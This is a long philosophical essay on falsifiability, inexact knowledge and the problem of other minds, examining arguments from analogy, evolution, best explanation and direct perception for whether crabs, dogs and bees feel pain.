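Karl Popper started from an asymmetry in logic. No number of wounded crabs guarding their wounds can prove that all wounded crabs do so, but a single one that doesn't would disprove it. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934) he argued that scientists should therefore make claims that observation could refute, and then try hard to refute them. Surviving these attempts doesn't prove a claim, and Popper thought it doesn't even make the claim probable. He used refutability to distinguish scientific claims from other claims, not as a test of whether a claim has meaning, which is how the Circle used verifiability.

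The claim that every crab that guards a wound feels pain is harder to test. A counterexample would be a crab that guarded its wound and felt nothing, but nobody can identify one by looking. Researchers have to derive an observable consequence from the claim, which requires further assumptions.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already seen this difficulty in physics. Duhem (1954), in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, first published in French in 1906, argues that experiments test hypotheses only in groups. Suppose that a hypothesis H and some assumptions A together imply an observation O:

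(H and A) → O

If the predicted observation O does not occur, then the hypothesis H or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we cannot tell which from logic alone. Ayer used much the same argument against Popper to show that nobody can conclusively refute a hypothesis any more than they can conclusively verify one.

When predictions failed, astronomers have sometimes kept the theory and dropped another assumption, and sometimes replaced the theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune. The problem with Mercury looked similar at first. Its orbit turned by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a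 new theory of gravitation.

Duhem thought that an experiment could not prove one theory by ruling out its rival. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The wave theory had predicted this, while Newton's particle theory had predicted the opposite, so many physicists took the result to prove that light is a wave. Duhem replied that the result counted only against the particle theory and its assumptions taken together, and that light might be something nobody had yet thought of. Later physics supported this second point, since light behaves in some ways like waves and in others like particles.

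The study of pain in crabs suggests that experiments are no easier to interpret in sciences without mathematical theories, although Duhem, who was writing about physics, thought they were. In the experiment described earlier, Barr and Elwood also gave some crabs morphine, and it did not reduce the rubbing that acid caused. Perhaps the rubbing was not a sign of pain, or perhaps morphine does not relieve pain in crabs. Experiments on how morphine acts on a crab's nerves could help, but they would require further assumptions.

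### Exactness and certainty

A mathematical result can be imprecise without being uncertain, like the earlier bounds of 3.1 and 3.2 on π. Looser bounds can be proved with two regular hexagons. One inscribed in a circle of diameter 1 has a perimeter of 3, and one circumscribed around it has a perimeter of about 3.464. The circumference of the circle, which is π, lies between the two. In the third century BC, Archimedes proved the much closer bounds of 223/71 and 22/7.

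Archimedes doubled the number of sides four times, to 96, which brings the perimeters to about 3.1410 and 3.1427. He could not calculate the square roots exactly, so he rounded in whichever direction kept the bounds valid. His two fractions differ by 1/497.

A measurement is usually both imprecise and uncertain. A surveyor who reports that a foundation is 9,910 inches long, give or take 10, has given only a range, and even the range may be wrong if the tape has stretched.

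People seem willing to count some rough answers as knowledge. In the first of two experiments in *Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth*, 829 participants read stories such as one about Drew, an engineer who takes a foundation to be 9,905 inches long when it is really 9,910. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated statements like "Drew knows the length" 4.41 on average when a rough answer was good enough for the task, and 3.35 when the task needed an exact one. True answers scored above 6. The paper provisionally concludes that knowledge does not require truth. But "Drew knows the length" does not specify how accurately he knows it, so some participants may have meant that he knew it to within ten inches, which was true.

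In the philosopher Timothy Williamson's account of inexact knowledge, what people know is always true. *Inexact knowledge 2.0* (Dutant and Rosenkranz, 2019) describes his example of a distant, unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in sixty directions. Suppose the hand is at 20 and the viewer's eyesight has a margin of error of 5. The viewer knows only that the hand is somewhere from 15 to 25. A viewer who guessed "20" would be right but would not know it, because the hand could have been at 21 and looked much the same.

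In this model, people can know something without knowing that they know it. The viewer knows that the hand is between 15 and 25, and for all they can tell, it is at 25. If it were at 25, they would know only that it was between 20 and 30, so they would not know that it was at 25 or below. The viewer therefore does not know that they know the hand is between 15 and 25.

Dutant and Rosenkranz found a flaw in the model. A viewer can surely know of several positions, such as 19 and 20, that they can't rule them out. But the model allows this only for the hand's actual position. If the hand were at 25, the viewer would rule out 19, and if it were at 15, they would rule out 21. The viewer can't exclude either case, so they can't be sure that 19 is still open, or that 21 is. Letting the margin grow as the hand gets further from where it seems to be fixes this. If the hand seems to be at 20 but is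 really at 25, the viewer's eyesight must be worse than usual, and in one version of the new model they then know only that the hand is between 10 and 30. Positions 19 and 20 fall within every such range, so the viewer can know that they can't rule out either one.

A vet's knowledge of how much pain a dog is in could be inexact in the same way. A margin of error is less useful for judging whether a crab feels anything at all, because if the only possible answers are yes and no, a range that includes both gives no information.

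### A difference of degree, or no independent check?

Someone who doubts what the clock shows can walk closer and look again, but there seems to be no similar way to check another creature's pain. Carnap still thought that claims about other minds differ from other empirical claims only in degree. A person can confirm "I am thinking of Vienna" more directly than anyone else can, but other people confirm such things every day. He called psychological states "intersubjectively confirmable but only subjectively observable", and admitted that most philosophers saw a more fundamental difference.

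Carnap imagined a piece of sugar in his mouth to show that there are intermediate degrees. Other people can confirm that it is square, cold or sour, more directly in some cases than in others. But these are properties of the sugar, which he could take out and hand to them, unlike the taste he was experiencing. The example therefore does not show that other people's access to an experience is also a matter of degree.

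Electrons and the distant past can't be observed directly either, but researchers can check one method of studying them against another. Physicists have measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops in an electric field, and also by measuring the noise in an electric current. Both methods depend on assumptions, as Duhem's view implies, but these are largely different, so the two results would be unlikely to agree if both were badly wrong. Historians can similarly compare a chronicle with coins and tax records.

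Several kinds of evidence also bear on whether crabs feel, including how they treat wounds, what they learn from injury and how their nerves are arranged. But each is evidence of feeling only if something that goes with feeling in humans also goes with it in crabs. If every method depends on such an assumption, agreement between them may not test it. Someone who sides with Carnap can reply that physics also rests on assumptions that no experiment tests alone, and that a theory of experience could earn support as a whole, as theories of the electron did. Someone who thinks other minds are a special case will answer that every new finding will still be about behaviour or nerves. The dispute is about whether anything could count as a check on a creature's feelings without already assuming which behaviour or nerves go with feeling.

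## Inferring other minds by analogy and by best explanation

Carnap used his two matchboxes to attack the argument from analogy, which is probably the reason most people would give for believing that others feel pain. The argument is that other people have bodies like mine and cry out when they burn themselves, as I do, so they probably feel what I feel. John Stuart Mill published the classic version in 1865, and it remained the standard argument for other minds until about the middle of the twentieth century. Many philosophers now argue instead that feelings are the best explanation of how other people behave. Researchers who attribute experience to animals often draw on both arguments, which have different weaknesses.

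### Mill's argument

Mill thought of a feeling as the middle link in a chain. Something happens to the body, a feeling follows, and the feeling leads to some outward behaviour. I know all three links in my own case, but in anyone else's I observe only the first and the last. His argument has three premises:

1. In my own case, certain changes in my body cause feelings, and those feelings cause certain behaviour.
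2. In my own case, the bodily changes would not produce that behaviour without the feelings.
3. Other people have bodies like mine, and in them the same changes regularly lead to the same behaviour.

Therefore, other people probably have feelings like mine between the bodily change and the behaviour.

Mill compared this inference with Newton's conclusion that the same force holds the planets in their orbits and makes an apple fall. Newton had to prove only that there was no need to suppose another force, not that no other force could be at work. Mill thought he likewise had no need to suppose that other people were automata, since the explanation he knew from his own case fitted them too.

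### Generalising from one case

The most common objection is that Mill had examined only one mind, his own. Benham's *Analogies and Other Minds* quotes a version by the philosopher John Dupré, who compares Mill's reasoning to concluding, after finding one radio, that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. One case is a poor basis for a conclusion about billions of people, especially when the question is whether that case is typical.

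Ayer replied that he had observed many cases, not just one. He had often felt pain, hunger and anger, in all sorts of circumstances, and each time he could note how he behaved. The philosophers Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson thought this did not help. Not everything a person does comes with a mental state, so Ayer's observations could show only that many instances of human behaviour do. That would still be true if some of the people he met had no mental states.

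Hyslop and Jackson accepted that the argument starts from one case and denied that this is a fault. People need many cases when one is not enough to establish what causes what, but sometimes one is enough. In Benham's example, chemists experiment on a single lump of gold and apply the result to gold in general because they have good reason to think that one lump is much like another. Benham thinks the inference depends on how similar the examined and unexamined things are, not on how many have been examined.

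Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, makes a related point with two urns of coloured balls. If the urns were filled independently, drawing a thousand balls from the first provides no evidence about the second. If someone filled both from one well-mixed sack, a single green ball from the first is some evidence that the second contains green balls. A sceptic who dismisses the argument from analogy because it rests on one case is therefore assuming that minds are like the independently filled urns, which is a factual claim that might be false.

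The objection does leave Mill's defenders needing to explain which similarities are relevant to feeling, and Mill's own case alone cannot show this. A person who has a navel can safely infer that others have one, but Sober, who owns a purple bow tie, should not infer that his readers do. Benham notes that a person also resembles a table in many ways, such as having three dimensions, yet nobody concludes that the table feels pain.

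### A conclusion nobody can check

Ayer once shared Carnap's objection that nobody can check the conclusion. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), he wrote in *Language, Truth and Logic* that no argument can make a completely unverifiable hypothesis probable. He allowed arguments from analogy only to things he could conceivably experience himself, which excluded other people's feelings.

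Ayer therefore took statements about other people's pain to describe their behaviour, but statements about his own pain to report private sensations. If a patient said "I am in pain", she would mean that she had a sensation, but Ayer would have to take her to be describing her behaviour. He came to see that this position was incoherent. For a time he held instead that other people's experiences were inaccessible only in practice. By the 1950s he had abandoned that view too and was defending the argument from analogy, although he thought nobody could ever check its conclusion directly.

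An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds gives several replies to the objection. Scientists accept many hypotheses that nobody will ever be able to check directly. The obstacle is practical in those cases and logical in the case of other minds, but it is hard to see why this difference should affect the strength of the existing evidence. The chance of getting more evidence later doesn't make today's evidence any stronger. Hyslop and Jackson added that anyone who could check the conclusion might find it false. If the possibility of confirming the conclusion would count in favour of the argument, the possibility of refuting it should count equally against it, and the two cancel out.

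These replies overlook a difference. Someone who opens many matchboxes learns how often similar boxes are empty, but nobody has been able to count how often similar behaviour occurs without similar feeling. So although the argument from analogy may still give good evidence, nobody can measure its error rate from experience.

### Learning what pain is

The philosopher Norman Malcolm thought that these objections missed the argument's "most fundamental error", which was to assume that people learn what pain is from their own case. In a 1958 paper, which Matthews (1998) quotes, he attributed this error to both versions of the argument then in use. One starts from the likeness between my body and other bodies. The other, by H. H. Price, starts from the likeness between my language and the noises and signs that others produce.

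If I had learned what "pain" means only by attending to a sensation of mine, it would be unclear what I meant by supposing that you had a pain. According to Wittgenstein, it does not help to say that you have the same thing I have when I am in pain. That is like explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here. The explanation gives the sentence no meaning, because the time of day depends on where a place on earth is in relation to the sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the danger as a second kind of solipsism. Mill wanted to avoid concluding that he could know about no mind but his own. If Malcolm was right, Mill's starting point implied that he could not even think about any other.

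A defender of Mill can answer that the argument does not depend on how anyone learned the word "pain". A child learns it from adults who see her fall and cry. Once she has learned it, she can notice that she is in pain when she burns her hand, and use this as evidence about someone else who burns theirs. Malcolm's point then counts against a theory of how people acquire the concept of pain, but does not refute the inference. This answer works better for people than for crabs, because adults teach the word by applying it to children and to one another, and this practice does not settle whether it also applies to an animal that rubs its leg. Malcolm's alternative to the argument from analogy was that behaviour is a criterion of pain, connected to it by the meaning of the word.

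### From like effects to like causes

Hyslop found a different fault in Mill's argument. Inferring your pain from your wince means reasoning from an effect to its cause, and similar effects can have different causes. A street can be wet because of rain or a burst pipe. Your wince might likewise have a purely physical cause and involve no feeling.

Hyslop therefore reasoned from causes to effects. My experience leads me to think that physical states of my body, particularly my brain, cause my mental states. Like causes have like effects, so if your brain is in the kind of state that causes pain in me, you are probably in pain too. The argument relies only on the uniformity of nature, which every science assumes. It would fail if two people could be in the same physical state but only one of them felt anything, as in philosophers' zombie thought experiments.

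Mill cited similar bodies as well as similar behaviour, but Hyslop's version relies on the similarity of bodies. This makes the argument safer for people and harder to extend to animals. A crab has no cortex, and its nervous system is arranged so differently from a human's that it is hard to say which of its states, if any, resemble the ones that cause human pain.

### Morgan's clocks and Morgan's canon

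In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan explained the difficulty by imagining a chronometer that could think. If it saw only the hands of other timepieces, it would suppose that a mainspring drove them all, because it knew of no other mechanism. If it could also open them, it would find some chronometers just like itself and infer that they had minds like its own, and that simpler timepieces built on the same principles probably had simpler minds of the same general kind. But it would decline to give an opinion about the kitchen clock, which had weights and a pendulum.

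Morgan compared the simpler timepieces to other vertebrates and the kitchen clock to insects, crustaceans and molluscs. He had no doubt that ants and bees learned from experience, but he thought their nervous systems were so unlike a human's that their mental states might be similar to ours or very different. He answered the suggestion that animals living in the same world must have developed similar minds by saying that they had not developed similar bodies.

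Morgan called his method doubly inductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two inductions as a step from oneself to other people and a step from people to other animals. In Morgan's own, slightly different description, psychologists use one induction to learn through introspection how their own minds work, and the other to find regularities in what other creatures do. They then interpret those regularities in terms of what they know of their own minds. On either reading, any conclusion about an animal's mind depends on what people know of their own, so a psychologist who misunderstands human pain will carry the mistake over to dogs.

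Because the method encourages people to see human minds everywhere, Morgan added the rule now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it. If a dog could have learned to open a gate by trial and error, its owner should not credit it with understanding the latch. Morgan later added that the canon does not apply where there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability.

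Morgan based his canon on evolution, although people often take it to be a preference for simple explanations. Different animals have evolved different combinations of abilities, so a dog might surpass people in one, fall short in another and lack a third, and nobody should assume without evidence that it has the third. Morgan admitted that it may be simpler to explain a clever action by reasoning than by a complicated history of learning, but he said that simplicity was no guarantee of truth. As an example, he said it would be simpler to suppose that the canyon of the Colorado had opened in a sudden rift than that a river had worn it away over ages.

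Sober objects that someone who follows the canon is less likely to credit an animal with a mental state it lacks, but more likely to deny it one that it has. The canon also gives little guidance about whether crabs feel pain, because it ranks mental processes as higher or lower and pain may be very low on the scale. The American psychologist Margaret Washburn endorsed the canon in 1908. She took it as a reason to attribute simple experiences rather than complex ones, and speculated about what an amoeba might experience.

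### Counting changes on an evolutionary tree

If minds are like Sober's urns, evolution gives a reason to think that some of them were filled from the same sack. Suppose that humans and dogs both guard their wounds, and that humans do so because they feel pain. Dogs might do it because of pain too, or because of some unfelt mechanism, A. Suppose also that their remote ancestors did not guard wounds at all. Each dot below marks a point where a new mechanism had to evolve:

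```
Dogs feel pain: one change

no guarding --●-- shared ancestor --+-- humans (pain)
                                    |
                                    +-- dogs (pain)

Dogs have mechanism A: two changes

no guarding ----- shared ancestor --+--●-- humans (pain)
                                    |
                                    +--●-- dogs (A)
```

If dogs feel pain, the mechanism could have evolved once, in a common ancestor of dogs and humans, and both species could have inherited it. If dogs instead have mechanism A, at least two changes must have happened. Biologists who reconstruct family trees generally prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer changes, which here is that dogs feel pain. The primatologist Frans de Waal used this argument to defend explaining animal behaviour in human terms.

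Sober shows that the argument depends on the behaviour being homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Suppose the dog is replaced with a crab, and that one species on the human side of the tree and one on the crab's side do not guard wounds. If guarding evolved only once, in the common ancestor, then both of those species must have lost it, which makes three changes. If it evolved separately in humans and crabs, there were only two. Separate evolution is therefore the simpler history, and it requires two changes whether the crab's mechanism is pain or A, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer either mechanism.

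Differences in the nervous system can have the same effect. If humans and crabs are known to guard wounds with different neural machinery, at least two changes must have produced it, and the number of changes is the same whether both kinds produce pain or only the human kind does. Sober mentions another exception in a footnote. If the common ancestor already had mechanism A, a single change is enough on either hypothesis, because pain could have replaced A before the two lineages split or in the human lineage alone. Someone who thinks unfelt protective reflexes came before feeling can therefore accept Sober's method without concluding that dogs feel pain.

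Fewer changes matter, in Sober's view, because of what they imply about probability. Let M be the mental trait, such as pain, that produces the behaviour. Sober assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, that no change is certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently once they have split. It follows that:

P(humans have M | dogs have M) > P(humans have M | dogs have A)

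Knowing that humans have M therefore makes it more probable that dogs have it too. The inequality does not show how much more probable, or whether the result is above one half. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sober's "Evolution and the problem of other minds"* (2003), another handout from the same course, criticises Sober for never making clear what the behaviour and the mental trait are supposed to be. The omission matters because the trait that evolves is a capacity for pain, and a dog with that capacity might still lick a particular wound without feeling any pain.

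### Pain as the best explanation

In 1984 the philosopher Robert Pargetter proposed inferring other minds without analogy. In his example, retold in Stemmer's *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* (1987), a man with a deep, bleeding cut in one hand clutches it with the other, looks pale, groans and says that it hurts. Pargetter argued that the best explanation is that the man is in pain. People believe in electrons for the same sort of reason. Nobody has seen one, but a theory that includes them explains what physicists observe better than its rivals do.

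The strength of the argument depends on the comparison with those rivals. Pargetter considered three: that God controls other people like puppets, that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and that other people have mental states entirely unlike mine. He rejected all three as implausible. In his view, the argument doesn't generalise from one case, because it doesn't start from one's own case. It can also extend to animals that behave quite differently from people, if feelings would explain what they do.

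Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that people still have to rely on their own case. The man's groans and clutching show that something inside him is causing them, but not that it hurts. Someone who had never felt pain could describe an inner state that injuries cause and that makes people groan, but would have no reason to add that it feels like anything. Pain is a plausible candidate because each of us knows from our own case that it exists and has such effects. Physicists, by contrast, can find electrons plausible without any such first-person knowledge. Melnyk concluded that a full answer to the problem may have to combine several arguments. Benham likewise thinks that analogy makes the hypothesis of pain initially plausible and that its explanatory success can then add support.

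### Where Hyslop and Tye disagree

The philosopher Michael Tye has applied similar reasoning to animals, using a rule from Newton's *Principia* that says to assign the same causes, as far as possible, to natural effects of the same kind. Pain causes people to guard their wounds, so if a crab guards its wound, it is reasonable to prefer the hypothesis that pain is the cause, unless there is reason to think otherwise. Negro and Mudrik note in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses* that Tye's strategy resembles inference to the best explanation but also depends on a likeness between people and animals.

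Hyslop rejected this step from like effects to like causes. One of Newton's own examples shows why Hyslop was wary. Newton listed the light of a cooking fire and the light of the sun as effects with the same cause. The rule holds for the immediate cause, since both shine because they are hot, but it fails for the source of the heat, which is burning in the fire and nuclear fusion in the sun.

Hyslop's point that similar effects sometimes have different causes does not refute Tye's rule, because the rule is only a default that evidence can override. The two still disagree about what to believe when nobody knows the cause. For Tye, the crab's behaviour supports the belief that it feels pain until someone finds a reason against it. Hyslop would want evidence that the crab is in the kind of physical state that causes pain.

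Sober's trees help to show that Tye's default has good support where two species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, and much less where they evolved it separately. How far the default extends also depends on what counts as a reason to think otherwise. If an unfamiliar nervous system is enough, the default hardly extends beyond vertebrates. If it is not, a defender of the default has to explain why differences between species' nervous systems matter so little, when a difference such as a severed nerve can abolish pain in a person.

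### Experience that does nothing

All these appeals to the best explanation assume that feelings affect behaviour, because the man's pain can't explain his groaning unless it makes him groan. Stemmer argues that neurological states between the injury and the groan would explain everything that pain was supposed to explain, including the man's words "I am in pain". A theory with both neurological and mental states adds unobserved things but no predictions, so by ordinary scientific standards the neurological theory is better.

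One reply is that pain might simply be a neurological state, in which case it adds nothing to the list. But the question is whether a given neurological state in another creature is pain. Another reply is that Stemmer's reasoning would also count against my own pain. An account of nerves and muscles could explain my groans equally well, and I would still know that I was in pain. The simpler explanation of behaviour may therefore leave out a real experience. This reply helps against Stemmer, but anyone who uses it must admit, with Melnyk, that one's own case is indispensable.

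The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in 1874 that there was no proof that consciousness ever causes anything in the body. Philosophers call the view that consciousness has no effects epiphenomenalism. Huxley relied on experiments with frogs that had lost large parts of the brain or had a severed spinal cord. In one experiment, a frog with a severed cord rubbed its skin with its foot when acetic acid was put on it below the cut, and if someone held that leg, the frog used the other. Huxley assumed that the frog could feel nothing there, since no signal could reach the brain. If a frog can rub off acid without feeling it, feeling seems unnecessary for that action.

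The experiment shows that an animal can aim a protective movement at the right spot, and even change limbs, without its brain. This makes it harder to infer pain from the crabs that rubbed their legs after Barr and Elwood injected them with acid. But the experiment does not show that feelings have no effect on an intact frog's behaviour, just as blinking without deciding to does not show that people never blink on purpose. Huxley also could not independently verify that the severed part of the frog felt nothing. He inferred this from cases of people with spinal injuries, so his case against using experience to explain behaviour itself depended on an analogy with humans.

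William James gave the best-known reply to the view that feelings have no effects in 1890. Pleasures and pains mostly match what is good and bad for the body. Burns hurt, and food is pleasant to a hungry person. James asked why, if feelings had no effects, burning shouldn't be delightful and breathing agony. An animal that enjoyed being burned would still pull away, because its nerves would make it, so natural selection would not remove the enjoyment. But if pain makes animals avoid things, then animals that found burning pleasant would have left fewer descendants. The match is what one would expect if feelings have effects, and otherwise looks like a coincidence.

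An epiphenomenalist can reply that some law of nature ties unpleasant feelings to the brain states that drive avoidance, so if selection favoured those brain states, the right feelings would come with them. That is possible, but the coincidence would remain, because nothing would explain why the law pairs avoidance with unpleasantness rather than pleasure. The match between how things feel and whether they are good for an animal isn't perfect, as sweet-tasting poisons such as lead acetate show, but we wouldn't expect natural selection to produce a perfect one.

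James's argument therefore makes it reasonable to think that feelings affect behaviour in creatures that have them. We cannot use it to identify those creatures, because each of us knows first-hand of a match between feeling and benefit only in our own case. It also does not show that any particular behaviour needs feeling, and Huxley's frog suggests that some surprisingly skilful behaviour does not.

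If Huxley was right that feelings cause nothing, Mill's second premise is false, and Pargetter and Tye lose their explanation. Hyslop's version still works, because it infers feelings from brain states and does not require feelings to cause anything. It is therefore a more robust argument about other people, though it is less useful for crabs.

### Distance from humans

Both arguments weaken as animals become less like people. This is obvious for the argument from analogy, because it rests on similarity. In Sober's model of descent, the correlation between two species is the product of the correlations along the branches that connect them. If each branch had a correlation of 0.9, two species separated by two branches would correlate at 0.81, and two separated by ten branches at about 0.35. These figures are illustrative and assume a uniform rate of evolution, but they show how a close relative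 can provide good evidence and a remote one very little. A creature from another planet would share no ancestry with us, so Sober thinks one's own case would be no guide to it.

Negro and Mudrik argue that inference to the best explanation also runs into this problem, even though scientists using it look only for what best explains the animal's behaviour. Scientists have learned from humans which abilities go with experience and which can operate unconsciously. To say that experience best explains what a crab does, they have to assume that this human pattern holds in crabs, which is what they were trying to find out. Arguing by analogy avoids this circularity because it starts from similarities, but scientists then have to explain why the differences don't matter. Negro and Mudrik recommend combining the two methods, so that each similarity counts only to the extent that it helps explain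 human experience. They accept that theories of consciousness are not yet good enough for this to settle the hard cases.

A weaker argument for experience is not an argument against it. When the numbers of changes on Sober's trees are equal, the count does not change the probability that a crab feels pain. Similarly, Morgan's imagined chronometer did not conclude that the kitchen clock had no mind or only a simple one, because it could reason only from its own works, which were no longer much help.

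## Whether another's experience can be observed directly

Mill and Pargetter disagreed about how people infer a feeling from a groan, but both assumed that people observe only the groan. It rarely seems that way in practice. A parent whose child falls off a swing does not notice a twisted face and then look for the best explanation. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher John Searle denied inferring that his dog, or the people in the room with him, were conscious. "I just treat them as conscious beings and that is that," he wrote.

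If people can observe some feelings directly, they may not need to infer them. Some philosophers think that ordinary perception is enough to observe another's feelings. Others have suggested connecting two brains, so that one person could have another's experience.

### Criteria and symptoms

In the Blue Book, which he dictated to students at Cambridge in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguished two ways of answering the question "How do you know?" Suppose doctors define angina, here meaning a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who has found the bacillus in a patient's blood can cite the criterion of angina, while one who has only seen an inflamed throat can cite a symptom, something that experience has shown to go with the bacillus.

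Someone has to observe a symptom together with the condition to establish that it is a symptom. Doctors can observe sore throats together with bacilli, but if other people's pain is hidden, nobody can observe their winces together with their pain. A criterion for pain doesn't need to be established this way, because the way people use the word "pain" connects the two.

Behavior can't strictly define pain, since people sometimes fake pain or hide it. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor objected in 1965 that Wittgenstein's followers had overlooked inference to the best explanation, which needs neither a definition nor an observed correlation. Children may learn to use "pain" as part of a theory of why people behave as they do. If so, they do infer other people's pain.

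Crispin Wright and John McDowell both accept criteria but disagree about how much they can establish. For Wright, a footballer who rolls on the grass, holding his shin and screaming, meets the criteria for pain, and a spectator who knows of no evidence to the contrary may reasonably claim that he is in pain. If a replay shows that nobody touched him, the spectator has to withdraw the claim. Wright admits that this leaves room for scepticism, because further evidence could always turn up.

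McDowell thinks that the spectator does not know the player is in pain if the player could have felt nothing and the spectator would still have seen the same thing. He therefore holds that a genuine expression of pain cannot occur without pain, and that a faker's screams only resemble one. On his view, when the player really is hurt, the spectator sees him expressing his pain, and that is enough to know that he is in pain. McDowell accepts that the two cases can look alike and that people sometimes confuse them. He concludes that people's ability to see pain is fallible, but denies that they see only "mere behaviour" when the pain is real.

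Both accounts extend fairly easily to a dog that yelps and holds up a paw. English speakers call that pain, so by Wright's standard the owner may claim that the dog is in pain until there is evidence against it. Usage helps less with a bee that lies on its back and buzzes. Beekeepers call a disturbed hive "angry", but sailors also call the sea angry, so this usage does not show whether bees feel anger. On McDowell's account, someone who hears the buzzing as distress can know that the bee is distressed, but only if the buzzing does express distress. Neither philosopher offers a way to find out whether it does.

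### Seeing that someone is angry

Fred Dretske argued that people can see that someone is angry without seeing the anger itself, just as they can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat. For Sally to know by looking that Tom is angry, the circumstances must be such that he would not look angry to her unless he was. A stranger might mistake Tom's concentration for anger, but someone who knows him well, such as his wife, might not.

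This condition only has to hold; Sally does not have to show that it does. An owner who has lived with a dog for years may therefore see that it is afraid when it cowers, if it never cowers in that way for any other reason. The condition could even hold for a bee. Suppose bees feel distress and buzz in a certain way only when they feel it. A gardener who hears that buzz and thinks the bee is distressed might then know that it is. If bees feel nothing, a gardener who forms the same belief on the same grounds is wrong, and neither gardener could tell which case they were in.

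Dretske also argued that people can see what someone feels, but that they presuppose, and do not know, that the person can feel at all. Few people would worry about presupposing this of Tom, but whether the bee can feel at all is in doubt.

Quassim Cassam combined Dretske's account with McDowell's. He agreed that Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing the anger, but held that Tom's behaviour manifests his anger rather than merely indicating it reliably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view allows Sally to know both what Tom feels and that he is a being who feels. An owner who sees a dog's fear in its cowering could likewise learn that dogs have feelings. The gardener can't learn that the bee has feelings by calling its buzzing a manifestation of distress, because that description already assumes that the bee feels something.

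### Expression and projection

Earlier in the twentieth century, the phenomenologists, who tried to describe experience as people live it, had denied that feelings are hidden behind behaviour. Max Scheler wrote in 1913 that people believe they are directly acquainted with another's joy in his laughter and with his shame in his blushing. He described three responses to a crying child. An adult may see the face without seeing distress, may see the distress and remain indifferent, or may see it and feel for the child. Seeing distress is therefore different from sympathising, because the indifferent adult sees it too. By the same reasoning, someone who sees misery in a dog need not be sentimental about dogs.

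Maurice Merleau-Ponty also thought that we can perceive grief or anger in someone's face or hands, but he did not think this gave us the other person's experience. We only see the grief that a grieving man lives through. Edith Stein similarly thought that empathy was direct but always imperfect, because if there were no distance between what we grasped and what another person felt, we would be that person.

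*Sharing the Flesh of the World* extends Merleau-Ponty's account to animals. People see at once that a dog chasing a squirrel is behaving and a rock rolling down a hill is not. A sceptic may say that an owner who finds a dog sad is projecting human sadness onto it. Merleau-Ponty replied that something about the dog must have prompted the projection. If the sceptic calls that a projection too, the owner can ask what prompted it, and so on. To stop the regress, the sceptic has to admit that the owner at some point experienced the dog as sad without projecting.

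Something can look sad without being sad, even if this is a good account of how the dog seems to its owner. Daniel Dennett points out that quite simple robots give people a powerful impression of sentience if they move in familiar mammalian ways at mammalian speeds. The movement creates this impression, whether or not the robot feels anything. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on animal consciousness replies that engineers built Dennett's favourite example, the robot Cog, to seem lifelike, and that such illusions don't discredit the perception of minds any more than photographs discredit eyesight. That reply is fair, but it is a little less reassuring about dogs than about wolves, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and may have favoured those that looked fond of them.

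### Reading a dog and reading a bee

The philosopher Dale Jamieson argued in 1998 that people perceive the mental states of animals. He pointed out that they attribute such states automatically, and that the practice makes sense of much behaviour and works well. People who can only infer that a dog is happy have to defend that belief with an argument. But if they can perceive its happiness, a dog that looks happy gives them a reason to believe that it is, and a sceptic needs strong evidence to overturn the belief. In the same way, when it looks as if it is raining, people have a reason to believe that it is, unless they learn that someone has left a sprinkler on.

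In 1989 Peter Carruthers argued from his theory of consciousness that no animal consciously feels pain, and that people therefore ought to suppress their sympathy for an injured dog. Someone who shares Jamieson's view, whom the encyclopedia calls a perceptualist, can answer that the sight of the dog is better evidence than the theory. That seems reasonable when the theory is as disputed as this one. But the answer depends on people being good at seeing pain in dogs, and someone may ask how we know that they are.

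Voltaire, attacking Descartes, claimed that people can see animals' minds just as they see human minds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*. His example was a dog that has lost its master, searches the house whining, and leaps about when it finds him. But Voltaire also asked why nature would have given the dog organs of feeling if it did not feel. Searle also thought behaviour was not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, citing him, points out that even radios behave in some of the ways that conscious people do. Searle argued that his confidence about dogs was justified because their eyes, ears and skin work much as his own do. Both men began with what they could see, but defended their conclusions using the kind of similarity on which the argument from analogy depends.

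People usually find out whether they are good at seeing something by learning when they were wrong. Radiologists get better at recognising tumours on scans because surgeons and pathologists later find out which shadows were tumours. Dog owners get some feedback too, since a dog that looks angry may bite, but a bite shows only that the owner was right about what the dog would do. Experienced beekeepers can often tell from the sound of a hive that the bees are likely to sting, but this skill does not show whether bees feel anger. When we judge other people's feelings, the feedback includes what they later say they felt.

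There is very little support for the claim that people can perceive a bee's feelings. The encyclopedia's entry suggests the same may be true of spiders and squid, which may express their mental states differently from mammals or have quite different ones. A bee might look busy while in distress, or look distressed while feeling nothing. On Dretske's account, someone might still know that the bee was distressed but could not show this to anyone who doubted it. The claim is better supported for dogs, though the reasons for trusting an owner's perception of a dog's feelings are largely the reasons for thinking that dogs are like people.

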